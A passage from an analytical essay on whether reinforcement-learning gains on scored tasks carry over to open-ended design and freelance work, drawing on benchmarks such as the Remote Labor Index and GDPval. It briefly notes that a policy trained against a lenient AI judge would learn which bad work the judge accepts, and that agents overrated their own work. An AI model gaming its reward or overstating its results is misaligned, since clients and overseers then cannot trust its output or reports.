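*Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) describes a way to vary pages without training, by giving the model a design schema along with the page's content. To test it, the researchers mixed ten pages made with a schema with ten from the ordinary prompt, and a judge repeatedly removed the page that looked least like the others. The schema pages were more varied for every model tested. However, the test measures only difference, so an ugly page could score as well as an original one. Shin and colleagues propose restoring some useful friction to the process,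 so that the person making the page has to challenge the default.

### Comparisons with people's pages

AesCoder, WebGen-R1, CommerceVibe and the model that Choubey and colleagues trained were compared only with other models, so even the blind comparisons by designers don't show whether any of them designs as well as a professional.

Designers' own work can enter the reward, however. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), designers commented on generated screens, marked them up, or corrected them in a design program. The researchers turned this feedback into pairs of better and worse designs and trained a reward model on them. A corrected screen shows the reward model a design better than the policy made, whereas a choice between two of the policy's own screens cannot. Because the designers saw only the best 8 of every 32 outputs, the reward model also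 needed examples of bad design, which the researchers took from an existing automatic scorer.

*Generative UI*, a Google paper by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), compares web pages built by a language model with pages built by freelance web developers for the same requests. The researchers gave the model detailed instructions and tools for building a page in answer to any request, but did not train it on design. The freelancers they hired could use AI tools, spent about three to five hours on each page and earned $100 to $130 per page.

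On 92 requests sent to a public chatbot site, raters preferred the freelancer's page 50.0% of the time and the model's page 35.3% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. On a second set of requests, mostly for information, they preferred the freelancer's page 55.5% of the time and the model's 30.0%. The description of the ratings does not mention hiding which pages people had made, so the test may not have been blind. The newest model in the study was Gemini 3, and raters had preferred its pages to those of each earlier Gemini model. A model that overtook the freelancers would still have to improve to match the best professional design, which is a higher standard than a freelancer's afternoon of work.

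## Whether skill at scored tasks carries over to open-ended work

Developers trained the design models in the previous section on design itself, using rewards that measured it only in part. They wouldn't need an exact score for design if RL on contests, bug fixes and proofs also made a model better at designing the neighbourhood bakery's page. The third premise of the sceptics' argument is that skill doesn't carry over in this way.

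### The student who only practises contests

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known version of the argument that skill at scored tasks may not carry over to other work. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours to become the best, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks current models resemble the first. Developers collect every contest problem they can find, generate more and train on all of them. This makes a model an excellent contestant, but its other abilities may not improve.

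He was trying to explain why models do so well on hard tests but make odd mistakes in ordinary use, such as fixing a bug by bringing back an earlier one. Part of his explanation was that when researchers choose RL tasks, they have in mind the tests on which they will later report scores.

However, this comparison mixes differences in talent and experience. A student who does well after 100 hours is probably more talented than one who needed 10,000, so the better career may come from talent rather than from skipping the extra practice. The student who practised for 10,000 hours also gave up that much other experience, whereas a model can train on contests and everything else if its developer pays for both. Still, a high contest score is weaker evidence of broader ability in a model that has trained on every available problem than in a person who has barely practised. METR's finding that maintainers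 would reject about half of the patches that pass a benchmark's tests is consistent with this, though it can't show how the models would have done without RL.

### Thousands of practice environments

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more hopeful in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They agree with the pessimists that the skills of models at the time broke down quickly outside the conditions of training, but they blame this on developers training the models on a small number of specialised tasks. All three work at Mechanize, a company that hires engineers to build RL environments, which are tasks packaged with the software to run and score them. The company therefore has a commercial interest in what they forecast.

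Barnett and colleagues base their forecast on an analogy with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, researchers usually pretrained a model and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, often better than models fine-tuned for those tasks. They expect the same from RL once developers train on thousands of varied environments.

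DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours to solve them, or nearly six years without a break. By one 2025 estimate, a developer would need tasks worth roughly 10,000 years of human work to spend as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining a leading model. That is about as much work as went into making the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

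Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*. Each task consists of a detailed specification and an existing program, and the policy has to write a program that behaves identically. This uses ProgramBench's exact-copy task for training. Existing software would supply the tasks, much as existing text supplies the examples for pretraining. Simple command-line tools would come first, followed by websites, professional software and games. The policy would practise following long instructions exactly, noticing its earlier mistakes and working on projects that would take a person months. Practice at noticing mistakes could be a real gain, because imitation teaches recovery from them poorly.

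Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests for these tasks take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of anything. They also doubt that replication training would lead to open-ended ability. They write that a model trained this way might complete very complex software from a precise design and still be poor at management and planning outside software. This doubt deserves some weight because it runs against their company's interest.

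Another reason for doubt is that the analogy with GPT-3 is weaker for creative work than for technical work. GPT-3's training text included many kinds of open-ended work, such as stories, advertisements and arguments. Barnett and colleagues require every RL environment to have an automatic score, so even ten thousand varied environments would contain only scored tasks. Replication also rewards the policy only for matching the original. A policy that copied Karpathy's menu app perfectly would get the maximum score, and it would not learn from its training that the app had no reason to exist.

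### Unfamiliar games and familiar design work

The brittleness that Barnett and colleagues described had become much less obvious by late 2026, at least on scored tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model into small games without explaining the rules. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model finished 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person tested. It worked out each game's mechanics, wrote them down as logical rules and made up its own shorthand for keeping track.

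The score depended heavily on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 17.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous top model. Even Astra's lower score is a large improvement on games the model had to figure out for itself.

The same announcement reports a much smaller gain on design. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, Astra scored 50.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.4%. The two tests use different scales, so a 2.6-point gain on design might be harder to achieve than a 40-point gain on the game. Still, this is roughly the pattern the third premise predicts, with fast progress on an unfamiliar game that has a definite end and slow progress on a familiar kind of open-ended work.

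### 240 freelance projects

Scores like these don't show whether a paying client would accept the work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried to find out by collecting 240 completed freelance projects, most of them from the hiring site Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio, games and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished result. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few long ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

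An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's work as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving evaluators a detailed rubric for each project, but abandoned this because work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. Rubric rewards fail in the same way during RL, but here no policy was trained against the rubrics, so the rubrics themselves must have been incomplete.

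The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable judgment because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree on 94.2% of them. Better evidence comes from a second exercise, in which the evaluators compared two agents' attempts at the same project and could also call a tie. They gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices, and picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

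Manus, the best agent in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

With so few successes, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could be luck. The margin of error for Fable 5 runs from about 11% to 20%, and even the low end is well above the 2025 results. An earlier figure of 16.1% for the same model covered only 218 of the projects because the US government had restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Progress has also been uneven between developers. On Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%,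 below the older GPT-5.

### What went wrong with the rest

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in about 400 of the 2025 evaluations. Work could have more than one fault.

| Fault | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistent from one file to another | 14.8% |

One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others produced childlike drawings, or designed a house that looked different from one view to the next. Some web games worked but looked amateurish.

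A program could catch several of these faults, for example by measuring a video's length or trying to open a file. A model that has learned on scored tasks to check its own work might well make such checks on a freelance project too. Poor quality is harder for a program to detect. If the agents had fixed every incomplete, corrupted or inconsistent piece of work and changed nothing else, 45.6% of their work would still have been too poor. Carry-over from scored tasks could therefore raise the automation rate far above its 2025 level without improving the agents' taste.

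Most of the agents' few successes were in creative work. They matched the freelancers on some sound effects, audio mixing, advertisements and logos, as well as on reports and interactive charts. Scale Labs notes that the agents could call separate models to generate images, speech and video. Much of the creative skill probably came from those models, so these successes are poor evidence that practice at code or mathematics had made the agents creative.

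The newer models' work looks much better at first sight. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports the July results, shows three projects side by side. In the first, the client wanted a 3D model and renders of an engagement ring with its stone changed from an emerald cut to a marquise cut. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The second was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The newer models' animations moved more smoothly and matched the timing of the voiceover better. In the third, an architectural job, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. None of Fable 5's three results would have passed as finished work.

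### A judge that was two to three times too generous

Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both versions in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its strictness using four earlier systems, then ran it on two other models. People had accepted 3.3% of the earlier systems' work.

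| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. The researchers think this happened because judging this kind of work takes the same skill as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D project in the right program and examine the geometry, and agents are still bad at using such programs.

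Suppose a developer had used this judge as the reward for GPT-5.5. The judge accepted about 43 of the model's projects, and people accepted at most 15 of those. At least 28 of the 43 rewards, or 65%, would have gone to work that no reasonable client would take. These errors occurred before any policy had trained against the judge, and a policy that did would soon learn which kinds of bad work the judge accepts.

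The judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it is useful for tracking progress. But in a group-relative RL update, it has to rank eight attempts by the same model at the same project, which are usually much closer in quality than the work of different models. Its accuracy in ranking models is weak evidence that it can rank these attempts.

### Comparisons with experienced professionals

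*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that covers more ordinary office work, gives a very different impression. OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks call for work such as spreadsheets, slides, legal documents and design files, and each takes an expert about seven hours. On 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

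The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of documents and slides, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. The test was not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models used many long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

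Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Because these figures include ties, the 84.9% means that professionals clearly did better in about one case in seven, but it doesn't show that the model usually did better than they did.

GPT-5.5 matched the freelancer on only 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, although it did at least as well as an experienced professional on most GDPval tasks. Part of the gap comes from the material, since AI handles documents and slides better than 3D models and video. But GDPval's prompts also include unusually complete instructions on where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out such details, GPT-5 did worse because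 it had trouble working out what to do.

That experiment is relevant to open-ended work because a client who asks for "a nice page for my bakery" has left out most of the detail that GDPval's prompts include. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at inferring missing details from context, and at asking a question when the answer would change the result, but its announcement includes no new score for shortened prompts.

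A better coding model can do worse at open-ended work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on its index of coding agents but scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's version of GDPval. That gap means the older model's work would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns on each task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped too early.

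Newer models have also competed on more creative work, such as interactive 3D scenes. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that human graders rated GPT-6.2 Astra highest on these scenes, at 1318 against 1271 for Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison included only models, so it doesn't show how either would do against a professional.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the actual work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two models that lead its general index of AI ability. For professional tasks whose results a program can check, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a top pass rate of 45.9%. This is nearly three times Fable 5's rate on the freelance projects, but the model is newer and the tasks are different, so automatic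 checking may not explain the higher rate.

### What else changed besides the training

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is real progress on open-ended work. RL received much more computing power over the same period, but the results can't show whether RL caused the gain, because the Center for AI Safety changed the test conditions along with the models.

In 2025 an agent could spend at most $30 on a project. In 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Each project could run for up to 24 hours, with a graphics processor when needed and more than 30 professional applications installed. The researchers also added a second agent that reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for revision. They found this especially useful because the first agent tended to overrate its own work.

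Separating the effect of the new conditions from that of the newer models would require running a 2025 model under the 2026 conditions. If it scored 5%, the new conditions would account for 2.5 of the 13.3 points gained, and the newer models for the other 10.8. If it scored 10%, the conditions would account for more than half. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is clearer evidence of a better model because both ran in the same software with the same kind of reviewer, though Fable 5 had three times the budget.

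GDPval shows that a model's work can improve without further training. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The share of agents that did this rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares disappeared. The prompt, somewhat better tools and a choice among four attempts together raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points.

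A better model also can't be credited to RL alone. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, RL and alignment. Pretraining on more or better text could improve a model's design judgment without any RL.

OpenAI also says that it gave Astra targeted training for professional settings, for example to include only the context that matters in a document. This weakens the scores as evidence of carry-over, because a model that gets better at slides after training on slides hasn't carried the skill over from other work. Sutskever's suspicion about how researchers choose their RL tasks applies here too. As customers start to ask about tests like GDPval, developers have a strong incentive to train on work that resembles them. That could be good for customers and make the third premise matter less in practice, but it wouldn't show whether the premise is true.

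### Testing carry-over directly

The cleanest test of whether skill at scored tasks carries over to design is still a blind comparison between a model trained with RL on scored tasks alone and the same model before that training, with the same briefs, prompt, tools and budget for both. If designers preferred the trained model's page 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would reliably detect the preference. A 55% preference would need nearly 800. The comparison would cost little next to training a leading model. The main difficulty is keeping anything that resembles design out of the training.

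Several experiments come close to this test, but each covers only one of its two parts. Some measure whether skill carries over from one scored task to another. The policy that learned to write provably correct code improved in a proof language it had not been trained on, and the SWE-MILE agent, trained on fixing bugs, got better at writing whole projects. A program still scored the work in both cases.

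Other studies train a model on exact checks and then have people judge the same kind of work. In the CommerceVibe study of product advertisements, RL on exact rules alone raised professional designers' ratings. The designers judged the whole advertisement, including qualities that no rule covered. However, the gain probably came from removing visible mistakes, and the policy had trained on advertisements rather than contest problems.

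OpenAI's summarisation study trained a policy on Reddit posts and tested it on news articles, with people judging the results. But the training reward was also based on people's choices, so the policy had already learned something about what readers like. Designers likewise judged Choubey and colleagues' design model favourably on types of task it had never seen. Its training reward relied partly on AI judges.

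These results make some carry-over likely. A model that has learned on scored tasks to follow instructions, check its files and recover from its own mistakes should make fewer of the errors that caused a large share of the freelance projects to fail. Its work would look better to a client even if its sense of design had not improved. The blind comparison could distinguish better execution from better design if the designers judged the execution and the idea behind the page separately. An improvement in execution alone would not refute the premise for the part of creative work that people find hardest to score.
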